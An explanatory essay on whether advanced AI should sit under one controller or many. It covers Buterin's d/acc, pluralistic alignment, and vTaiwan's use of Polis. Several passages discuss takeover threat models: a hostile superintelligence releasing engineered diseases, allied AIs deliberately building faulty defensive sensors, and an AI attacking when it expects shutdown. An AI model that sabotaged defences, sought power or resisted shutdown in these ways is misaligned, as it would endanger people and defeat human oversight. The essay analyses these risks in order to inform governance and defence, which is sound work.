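# Plurality and d/acc: the case for many AI systems under distributed control

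## One dominant aligned AI or many: the question and the people

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Most writing on the subject is about the technical problem of how developers could get a very capable system to do this reliably. Even if they solve it, a political problem remains. Somebody has to own the aligned systems, choose their goals and correct them when they go wrong, and there could be one owner or many. The choice matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, because a lead in that technology might make its holder too powerful for anyone else to challenge.

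One answer is a single dominant aligned system, meaning one AI, or one developer's AI, that is built to act well and is too strong for any rival to check. The other is an ecosystem of many AI systems with different owners, values and tasks, none able to overrule the rest. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, are among the best-known critics of putting AI under one controller.

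### The case for one system

That case takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code. All of these could solve global coordination problems.

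An arms race is the clearest such problem. Two states would both be safer if neither built a certain weapon, but each builds it because it cannot trust the other and no higher authority can hold both to an agreement. A singleton could enforce one. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone might have shared, and long-run competition that favours whatever spreads fastest, whether or not anyone wants the result. In AI, developers who fear losing a race have a reason to cut safety work, and a singleton would remove the rival they fear.

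A singleton could also stop other people from building dangerous things. In his later work on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom considered the hypothesis that some technologies are so destructive that civilization would almost certainly be devastated unless it greatly strengthened policing and global governance. A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his conclusion that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason for wanting them. Bostrom also discussed the downsides. Aligned AI does not remove the worry. Another forum essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, is about a world in which self-improving AI spreads to many hands and the first such systems probably take orders from whoever runs them. Alignment could work as designed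 in that world and still leave everyone exposed to the worst owner.

Another argument for a single system is that it needs aligning only once. Beren Millidge, who sets out both sides in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), notes that in a world of many AIs nobody can ensure that all of them are aligned. Competition may also erode good values, since an AI that spends part of its effort on helping humans can lose ground to one that spends everything on growth. To use invented numbers, suppose each new system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, independently of the others. One system then gives a 90 percent chance of a good outcome, but the chance that twenty systems are all aligned is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent.

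Whether all twenty must be aligned depends on what Millidge, like Buterin, calls the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking or protecting easier. If attack is much easier, one rogue system may be enough for catastrophe, and the relevant figure is the 12 percent chance that all twenty are aligned. If defence can keep up with attack, a large aligned majority can contain a rogue, much as societies contain their criminals. On the same invented numbers, the chance that at least eleven of the twenty are aligned is above 99.99 percent, which makes the singleton's one-in-ten chance of failure look very high. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems fail independently, and twenty systems that developers trained in much the same way would tend to fail together.

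"Only once" also means there is only one attempt. Millidge doubts that anyone could have aligned GPT-4 in 2015, before seeing it or its precursors. The methods that later worked tolerably well came from trial and error on earlier models. Bostrom saw the same weakness in singletons generally, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." A badly run state loses people to emigration, falls behind its competitors, or copies what works in neighboring states, but none of these remedies is available under a bad singleton. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

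*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how one AI project could come to govern the world. A project is the first to build AGI, an AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, and its governing board decides what the AGI is aligned to. If the AGI then quickly brings about superintelligence, the project gains an advantage that nobody else can contest, and the board's decisions amount to world government. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could watch it and take it over.

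Forethought therefore leans towards a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, on explicitly temporary terms that the members must later renegotiate. Each country would have a fixed voting weight, so that no member could seize control by multiplying its population. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not say that they are right all things considered. Still, this is probably the most attractive form of the single-system idea, with many governments sharing control for a limited time. The main difficulty is that when the terms expire, no outsider will be able to force the members to renegotiate them.

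Whether one project could pull that far ahead is an empirical question. Millidge argues that it would require a self-improving AI to double its capability in much less time than the leader's head start over its nearest rival. If training each successor takes three to six months and the rival is a few months behind, the leader gets very few doublings. Millidge leans weakly against a runaway lead but is quite uncertain.

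### Three things that "many" can mean

People who agree that AI should serve many values may have different arrangements in mind. For example, a religious school, a hospital and a newspaper might each use AI to answer questions about assisted dying. The school would want answers from within its faith. The hospital would want answers that give the law and the clinical protocol, then a quick handover to a doctor. The newspaper would want each side's arguments, with sources and no verdict.

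Many AI systems could have different owners, with each institution running its own. Even organisations that could never train a large model themselves could do this by using open weights, which are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can run or change the model. A school could then retrain its system, or a hospital could switch its own off, without asking a supplier.

Competition between AI providers might bring some of the same benefits. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models a market in which providers with their own aims serve users with different preferences. If the market as a whole meets a certain alignment condition and providers can tailor their models to each user, then in every equilibrium each user does as well as with a fully aligned model, even when no single provider is aligned with any user. This result depends on competition,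 so it does not apply to a provider that has outgrown all its rivals.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, favour many AIs for another reason. They expect deep scientific breakthroughs to come from groups of agents that think differently rather than from one superintelligent agent. One company could own every agent in such a group, so their argument supports variety in how agents think but not distributed control over them.

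**One model that respects many values.** All three institutions could instead use the same company's model, if its developers had trained it to cope with disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, described three ways to do this. An "Overton" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, or one answer that combines them, which is close to what the newspaper wants. A "steerable" model adopts a perspective on request, which would suit the school and the hospital. A "distributional" model reproduces the spread of opinion in some population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this last aim as a formula:

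$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and the right side is how often people in the reference group *g* give that answer. If 70 percent of the group approve of assisted dying, the model should express approval in about 70 percent of its replies. A pollster might find this useful, but a hospital would not.

Steering is hard to verify from a model's answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how faithfully models followed an organization's own way of reaching decisions. In one domain, models that differed greatly on this measure produced about equally accurate outputs. So the hospital could test a model, see correct answers, and discover only in an unusual case that the model had never followed hospital policy.

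Modular pluralism falls between one model and many. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes it as a large base model working with a pool of smaller ones, each trained on text from a different political or cultural community. The base model summarises the community models' outputs, picks the most relevant one, or combines their probabilities. The school might even own the small model that represents it, but whoever runs the base model would still decide when its output is used.

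**One model whose values people choose by vote.** The best-documented trial is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals using Polis, open-source software that groups people by how they vote on short statements. The participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group tends to agree. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own written principles, and trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the model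 trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the procedure as a kind of majority rule, which is a little unfair, because a statement's consensus score falls if any one opinion group rejects it, however popular it is elsewhere. This doesn't help the school, though. A rule that the AI should teach the school's doctrine would fail as soon as another group disliked it, so the school gets only the rules it shares with everyone else. The software also found only two opinion groups among the participants, so a small faith with members in both would have had no weight of its own.

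OpenAI has run a similar exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to contested prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model that ranked the same answers by the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred some and set others aside, and conceded that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), recorded the crowd's values as explicit scoring criteria, so that others can inspect why people preferred an answer. This makes the public's advice clearer, but OpenAI still decides whether to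 follow it.

A singleton could offer everything in the last two arrangements. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton need not be monolithic, and that it might contain a huge variety of independent agents and take its goals from its inhabitants' elected representatives. So the two camps disagree about whether the school, the hospital and the newspaper should all depend on the same controller for their answers, but not necessarily about whether those answers should differ.

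### Buterin, Tang and Weyl

Buterin came to the question through Ethereum, which he created at 19 and which became the world's second most valuable blockchain (Fortune, 2023). A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that nobody has to trust a central operator. Ethereum's developers have worked for years to stop any one piece of software or group of investors from dominating the network.

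In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" against what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was also arguing online for building faster. Others, many of them in the effective altruism movement, feared that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and wanted developers to slow down. In November the board of OpenAI tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but gave way after employees threatened to resign en masse. The trade outlet Unchained presented the episode as a fight between the two movements. Buterin instead saw five people making a momentous decision on secret information and refusing to explain it.

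His reply, a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism", appeared on November 27. In it he proposed d/acc, a programme of speeding up defensive, decentralized technology ahead of offensive or centralizing technology. Two days later, Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combined many ideas that people usually think are in tension. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, admired the essay for reaching readers in both camps. But Buterin also doubted in the essay that a balance among superintelligent systems would hold by itself.

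Tang and Weyl came from democratic politics and economics. Tang was Taiwan's digital minister from 2016 to 2024, as New America's *How Technology Can Reinvigorate Democracy* records, and is known for public consultations that used Polis, including one on Uber. Weyl co-wrote *Radical Markets*, founded the organisation RadicalxChange and leads research at a Microsoft group on plural technology. Their joint book, *Plurality*, sets out a programme for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences without erasing them, and places that programme between techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance. The title plays on the Mandarin 數位, which means both "digital" and "plural", as Plurality's *Seeing Plural* explains.

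Weyl and Tang wrote the book the way it recommends. The text was developed in public on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and anyone may copy or alter it, with or without credit. In *About the Authors*, they say that dozens of community members did "most of the total work". By the launch, which RadicalxChange's *⿻ 數位 Plurality* (2024) announced in May 2024, they had also promised to give up their own control. The project's Plurality documentation sets out a plan for the community to take charge once printed copies existed. The demonstration is appealing, but it was an easy case because the contributors were volunteers who mostly liked the idea, and a reader who disagrees can copy the files and write another version for free. A hospital that disagrees with the maker of its AI cannot leave so easily unless the model's weights are open and the hospital can afford to run it.

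Buterin, Tang and Weyl all distrust concentrated control, and Buterin's essay explicitly allowed for Weyl's kind of pluralism and praised Polis. But they start from different fears. Buterin thinks first about attack and coercion. He would ask whether the hospital can keep intruders out of its system, and whether a supplier or a government can read its records or cut it off. He favors secure hardware, cryptography and open-source code. Tang and Weyl think first about people who disagree but have to live together. They would want patients and nurses to have a say in what the hospital's AI does, and the school and the hospital to be able to agree on a common rule for a pupil who is also a patient. Strong encryption would not settle that rule, and even after a well-run consultation the hospital would still need to protect its records from thieves.

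## Buterin's d/acc: the argument against a single controller

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and has revised it in several essays since. The argument has four main premises:

1. Superintelligence could kill humanity or permanently take away its power over its own future.
2. Whoever controls an AI far stronger than all the others can rule without anyone's consent.
3. Nobody can know in advance that a controller deserves this trust, and rivals who each think themselves the good side will race.
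4. People can make defence outpace offence, so that it is safe for many hands to hold power.

The argument depends most on its premise about defence. If attack stays easier than defence, spreading powerful AI among many owners mostly increases the number of people who can do great harm.

### The machine and its owner

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that his probability of an AI outcome as bad as extinction had fallen from about 10 percent to 8 or 9, partly because the previous year's progress had seemed slower than many people expected. Later progress has weakened that reason, and *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He thinks the risk depends on whether AI is more like the printing press, which frightened people and turned out well, or like a new species displacing a less intelligent one.

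Buterin is generally optimistic about technology because newer technology has fixed problems that older technology caused, such as smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. Critics reply that people had years to work on those problems, whereas humanity may get only one try with superintelligence. Buterin accepts that AI is an exception that calls for unusual care, and he proposes building defences beforehand, though this helps only if the builders guess roughly what the attack will be.

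Buterin gives equal weight to the danger of an AI that obeys its owner. He told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power into one trusted organisation would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". He also ran nine polls on Twitter asking whether people would rather see advanced AI monopolized by a single group or delayed by ten years. A majority chose delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, called the polls "extremely unscientific but probably high-signal". Buterin is also famous for decentralized software, so his followers are more likely than most people to dislike monopolies.

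In *Balance of power* (2025), Buterin explained how one owner might get so far ahead. Distance, internal conflict and the difficulty of communicating used to hold large organisations back, and their discoveries leaked out when workers changed jobs or rivals took products apart. Automation now lets an organisation operate worldwide with very few people. The organisation can also sell software that customers may use but not inspect or alter, so it keeps control even as its ideas spread. The reduced need for people seems to me the more serious change politically, because it leaves fewer people who could constrain a ruler by refusing to help.

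### Why many AIs might not stay balanced

An obvious remedy is to have many companies develop many AIs, so that none grows far stronger than the rest. Buterin calls this "polytheistic AI", and he doubts that it would be stable. He explained the problem to 80,000 Hours in terms of growth rates. Suppose that a system's capability *x* grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{1+a}$$

If *a* is zero, growth is exponential, and a leader that starts out twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If *a* is above zero, growth speeds up more than in proportion to capability, and the lead widens. In an invented example, *a* is 1, *k* is 0.1 per year, and the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. After four years the leader reaches 10 and the follower about 1.7, making the leader six times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithm that multiplies effective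 computing power by a hundred. Whoever found it first could use it to find the next such improvement before anyone else.

Ethereum gave Buterin a practical reason for doubt. The people who run the network choose among several programs, called clients, and a fault in a client that most of them used could disrupt the whole network. According to Coinlive's summary of Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism*, the share of the leading client, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Buterin attributes the drop to "human intention and coordinated action" rather than any automatic market process.

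Ethereum was also a fairly easy case, because its clients do much the same job and the people choosing among them largely agreed that dominance by one client was bad. Neither is true of frontier AI. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that computers became smaller and more widely distributed from the 1970s, but AI improves by using more data, power and computing equipment in ever larger data centres. Few organisations can pay for that, and they may capture most of the money AI makes.

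Buterin therefore wants AI to extend what people can do, with a person directing it at short intervals, rather than relying on a balance among independent machines. In *d/acc* (2025), he restated the plan: developers would favor tools over highly autonomous agents today. Virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces would then tighten the feedback between person and machine. The eventual superintelligence would closely combine the two. A tool that keeps checking what its user wants should not do anything catastrophic unless the user intends it.

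He was still defending this in February 2026, when a developer described building an autonomous agent. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing," he replied in a post that ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reproduced. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suspects that merging with AI is a vain hope. One reason to agree with him is that a person who approves each step slows the system down, so a competitor can gain an advantage by removing that person. The plan therefore also needs some way to restrain a race between competitors.

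### Making attacks fail

The offence-defence balance matters politically as well as militarily. Buterin's examples of good defence are Switzerland and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of general conflict followed by rule by the strongest. d/acc is an attempt to build something like mountains with technology, in four fields:

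- **Physical defence.** Solar panels and batteries can keep a town supplied after an attack on the grid.
- **Biological defence.** Air filtration removes viruses from a room, including viruses that nobody has identified.
- **Cyber defence.** A zero-knowledge proof lets people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. For example, someone could prove that they hold a country's passport without showing which citizen they are.
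- **Information defence.** Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches a correction to a post when users who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

In July 2025, Buterin tested the idea against "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In it, a hostile superintelligence called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

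Buterin roughly estimated how much biological defences could reduce the transmission of airborne disease. Better air quality might cut it by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and stronger immune defences in the airways by 1.5. Together these give a factor of 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 brings the figure to one or below, but dividing by 10 leaves it above one, and measles would still spread. The estimate is encouraging, but it has little margin and assumes that nearly everybody adopts all three measures.

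Buterin also named three conditions for a successful defence. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary. He would counter persuasion by giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. This AI could be somewhat weaker than Consensus-1 and still be useful.

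Critics have answered that a superintelligence could get around the defences by finding a method of attack that nobody had thought of, and that any list of human precautions would show it which methods to avoid. They also question whether AIs could be trusted to build the defences. In "AI 2027" the best AIs are all allied, so they could deliberately make poor filters and faulty sensors. Even hundreds of separate companies might not help much if they all trained their systems on similar data by similar methods.

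Buterin replies to the first point that an AI already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. I find this persuasive for an AI that can wait, but less so for one that expects its makers to shut it down. The point about allied AIs is harder for him to answer, because his own conditions require defenders that the leading AI does not control. His argument works if the world already contains several independent AIs of nearly equal strength, but he doubted that such a balance would hold by itself.

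### Liability and a pause button

By January 2025, Buterin had decided that the best criticism of his first essay was that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. So he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

Buterin's first choice was legal liability. He would place much of it on users, since they decide what an AI does, and this would favour tools that follow their users closely. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also extend liability to the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most unusual proposal was to make the owners of hacked equipment liable for what an AI did with it. If an AI took over a laboratory's machines, the laboratory would share liability, which would give every laboratory a reason to secure its machines beforehand.

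If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept an emergency "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a chip that required weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody would have a practical way to exempt a favoured army or company.

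This gives three organisations a switch over most of the world's AI, which is odd in a programme for decentralization, but their power is narrow. Each body could stop its rivals' machines only by stopping its own too, so nobody could use the switch to pull ahead. A body could still threaten to withhold its signature to extract something else. Buterin described both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because he thought a laptop would probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

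Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, objects to restrictions of this sort. He argues that AI regulation tends to concentrate power in governments and established companies, and that people are safer when many of them can build and own powerful AI. Buterin also fears monopoly, but he replies that acceleration without a preference for defence does not solve the underlying problem. Where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. He adds that such acceleration offers no good way to stop AIs from taking power from humans altogether.

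Buterin supports slowing AI to buy time for defence, but he opposes a general halt to technology. In January 2025 he wrote that strategies of deceleration "cannot work forever", because whoever cheats gets ahead, though he cited nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success. Six months later he wrote, "Slowing down superintelligent AI is still good," adding that its arrival in ten years would be less risky than in three, and in thirty less risky still. He thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to slow it.

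*Balance of power* instead proposes helping laggards catch up. Buterin wants governments to force technology to spread, and cites the European Union's common charging port and China's technology-transfer rules as precedents. He suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with the rate falling to zero for companies that share their technology. He also favours "adversarial interoperability", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making products that work with a company's system without its permission. One example is an independent app that shows a social network's posts but lets users choose their own filters. These measures would weaken monopolies, but most do not distinguish defensive technology from offensive technology. A rule that forced AI companies to share their discoveries would help people design viruses as well as vaccines.

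### Plan C and the good side's race

In his latest essay, dated November 28, 2026, Buterin replies to Scott Alexander, the blogger and co-author of "AI 2027". Alexander had written against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that employees who believe their AI company is recklessly endangering the world should resign and explain their fears to the media and governments. Alexander wanted to leave room for what he called Plan C. As Buterin summarizes it, companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They use the lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up.

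The plan is attractive because if every worried employee resigned, the people left at the frontier would be those who worried least. But it provides only as much time for safety work as the coalition's lead allows. A coalition four months ahead gets at most four months, and only if it correctly recognises the dangerous moment.

Buterin's objection is mainly moral and comes from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had praised "asymmetric" weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for both sides. A technical lead is like violence in that it helps whichever company holds it. Buterin also applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because, if several laboratories adopted it, each might treat the others' speed as a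 threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public.

Buterin is fair to Alexander's motives. He quotes Alexander on the timing of the release, and he describes the plan as wise in tone and an effort to do right under bad incentives. But he goes too far when he says that it amounts to "basically the exact same thing" as an openly domineering call for America to win. Unlike a plan for national dominance, Plan C requires the leader to stop and use its lead to work on safety. The two become the same only if the leader fails to stop. Buterin has good reasons to expect that, but it is a prediction about how companies behave under pressure, not part of the plan.

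EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) makes Plan C sound even harsher than Buterin's own summary does. It describes a company that halts rival development around the world, while in Buterin's summary the careful companies pause only among themselves. His worry about rule without consent applies much more directly to a worldwide halt, which would require power over people who never agreed to the plan.

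Buterin also asks who would benefit if the plan worked. EconoTimes reports him as saying that the major laboratories' proposals for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. He has no way to make the less careful companies slow down when the careful ones do. He lists resigning in protest, leaving quietly, and doing purely beneficial work as options for worried employees.

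### Open weights

If a large lead is dangerous, it makes sense to help others keep up, and open weights are the most direct way. Buterin argued in 2025 that defence is unrealistic precisely in the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead. He did not go so far as to say that publishing the results makes faster progress at the frontier good. By November 2026 he was expressing sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. He found it hard to take seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers", meaning that they train their models on the outputs of other companies' models.

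American politics was moving the other way. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Techdirt described talk in July of keeping Chinese models out of the United States, and accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting limits on everything that makes open models good. In November, Meyers's *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) examined whether anyone could implement a ban and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own digital systems.

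The case against open weights is that attackers can use them too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. This is hard to dispute for a sufficiently dangerous model, because nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed service.

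For people who find this convincing, Buterin suggests a "transparent sandbox". According to EconoTimes, it would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions so that no one organisation could easily control the complete set. A model generally needs all its parts to work, so each jurisdiction could probably stop it by withholding its share. Buterin's essay also asks how he would pursue safety if he believed more strongly that superintelligence was imminent and open models were dangerous. Split weights seem to be part of his answer, which may explain why they look inconsistent with his support for open weights. Like the soft pause, they would give several parties a veto and none of them sole command, but the parties could still agree to misuse the model together.

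For software, Buterin expects defence to win in the end. If powerful bug-finding AI is openly available, developers can run it on their own code and fix the flaws before release. Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most security experts, and that if only an attacker had such a tool, the attacker would find many bugs in the short term.

Even then, somebody has to install the fixes. Suppose criminals pair an automated hacking tool with a cheap open model, but the software's makers have already fixed every flaw the criminals try to use. The criminals can still easily attack any hospital that has not installed the fixes, though not one that has. A ban on open models would protect the unpatched hospital only if the criminals could not use a closed model instead, perhaps through a stolen account.

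Buterin could be right that good defences are possible but wrong that they will keep pace with attacks in practice. An attacker can start using a new model the day it appears, while thousands of hospitals and small firms each have to find the staff and money to update their systems.

To reduce this delay, Buterin proposes making the owners of hacked equipment liable. Liability would give a hospital a strong reason to fix its computers, but it might also persuade small hospitals to hand their security to one of a few large suppliers, leaving many hospitals dependent on the same company.

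## vTaiwan and Polis: how they work and what they achieved

Even with Buterin's defences, people would still have to decide which rules to share. Tang and Weyl's main evidence that technology can help with this is vTaiwan, a public consultation process that began in 2014. It gathers opinions online and holds meetings of the people a rule would affect.

### From an occupied parliament to a draft rule

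In spring 2014 Taiwan's government tried to rush a trade agreement with China through parliament. Students and activists who feared it would give China too much influence over the economy occupied parliament and other government buildings for more than three weeks. The protest, known as the Sunflower Movement, stopped the agreement and left the government looking for ways to regain trust. At a hackathon that December, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked a community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Tang was among the g0v programmers who had supported the protest.

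Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes four stages:

1. **Proposal.** Anyone can bring a topic to a weekly open meeting. It goes forward only if the responsible government body agrees and vTaiwan's facilitators adopt it.
2. **Opinion.** For about a month, organisers publish background material in plain language, officials answer questions within a week, and people vote on one another's statements in Polis.
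3. **Reflection.** A facilitator leads a live-streamed meeting of officials, experts and interested groups, starting from the statements that won broad support online.
4. **Legislation.** Participants and officials turn any rough agreement into a guideline, a regulation or a bill. A government that rejects the result should explain why.

The organisers can return to an earlier stage if a discussion is not ready to move on. The government must consent at the first stage, so a ministry can avoid an awkward subject by declining it.

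### How Polis finds agreement

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the tool's makers, describes the method step by step. A participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's. Tang told MIT Technology Review (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018) that without replies, trolls have much less reason to troll.

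The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people vote on only some statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because people with so many filled gaps would bunch together in the middle.

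A table with 200 columns is hard to visualise, so Polis reduces it to a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a standard method. This finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining difference. For example, if the people who like Uber's service mostly also dislike strict licensing, one axis can represent both opinions. People who vote alike end up close together on the map. The values filled in for missing votes pull people who voted on few statements towards the centre. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the distance doubles.

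Polis then divides the people on the map into opinion groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each point to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It does this for two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and clearly separated groups.

Finally, the software gives each statement *s* a score for group-aware consensus:

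$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

Here *A* is the number of people in group *g* who agree with the statement, and *N* is the number in that group who voted on it, including those who passed. Each fraction estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted. The software multiplies the fractions for all the groups, so a low fraction for any one group lowers the whole score.

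Suppose there are two groups, of 90 and 10 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85 | 1 | 86% | 86/92 × 2/12 ≈ 0.16 |
| B | 65 | 8 | 73% | 66/92 × 9/12 ≈ 0.54 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks statement B first because the share of the ten people who agree counts as much as the share of the ninety. This protects a minority from being outvoted. The scores are useful only for ranking statements within one consultation, because they fall as the number of groups rises. A statement that 70 percent of every group supports scores about 0.49 with two large groups, but about 0.17 with five.

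### Uber

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013, and its UberX service let drivers carry paying passengers in their own cars. The transport ministry considered this an illegal taxi business. vTaiwan's earlier consultations had depended on all domestic interests joining a working group, and Tang says this did not work for Uber. In the summer of 2015 the organisers tried Polis instead. They invited taxi and Uber drivers, bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider public, and asked whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental firms.

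Accounts of the turnout differ widely. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* says more than 4,500 citizens voted on 145 statements. *Sorting a Public*, for which Moats and Tseng obtained the daily data, counts 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. *Independent Research* (2022), a set of project notes on the same consultation, gives 4,844 participants but only 1,275 whom the software placed in groups. The larger totals probably include people who opened the page and did little else, so the number who shaped the result was closer to 1,250.

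The software found two camps, for and against Uber. The main axis of the map accounted for 22 percent of the variation in votes. The second, which related more to regulation in general, accounted for only 6 percent, because most people in both camps favoured some regulation. According to MIT Technology Review, each camp began writing statements that might appeal to the other, and almost everyone eventually approved seven of them. These included calls for a fair regulatory regime, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to work with several fleets. Small and colleagues add that both camps strongly favoured compulsory liability insurance.

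On August 27 the organisers took six joint recommendations to a public meeting. Its transcript, on archive.tw (2015), shows that much was still unsettled. The host said some of the six were contradictory. A ministry official called Uber a high-grade version of the unlicensed taxis that already waited at stations. He or she added that cities had too many taxis and that their drivers earned little. Uber described itself as a matchmaker between drivers and passengers. Taiwan Taxi, an established fleet, complained that it had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise its prices at busy times. One participant repeatedly asked which company stood behind Uber's promised insurance of NT$20 million, and was told only that nobody had brought the policy.

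The meeting put pressure on each side to offer something. As Tang recalls, Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. The taxi fleet offered to launch a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if the ministry allowed flexible pricing, and the ministry agreed. Moats and Tseng report that the ministry later revised several regulations in line with the consensus.

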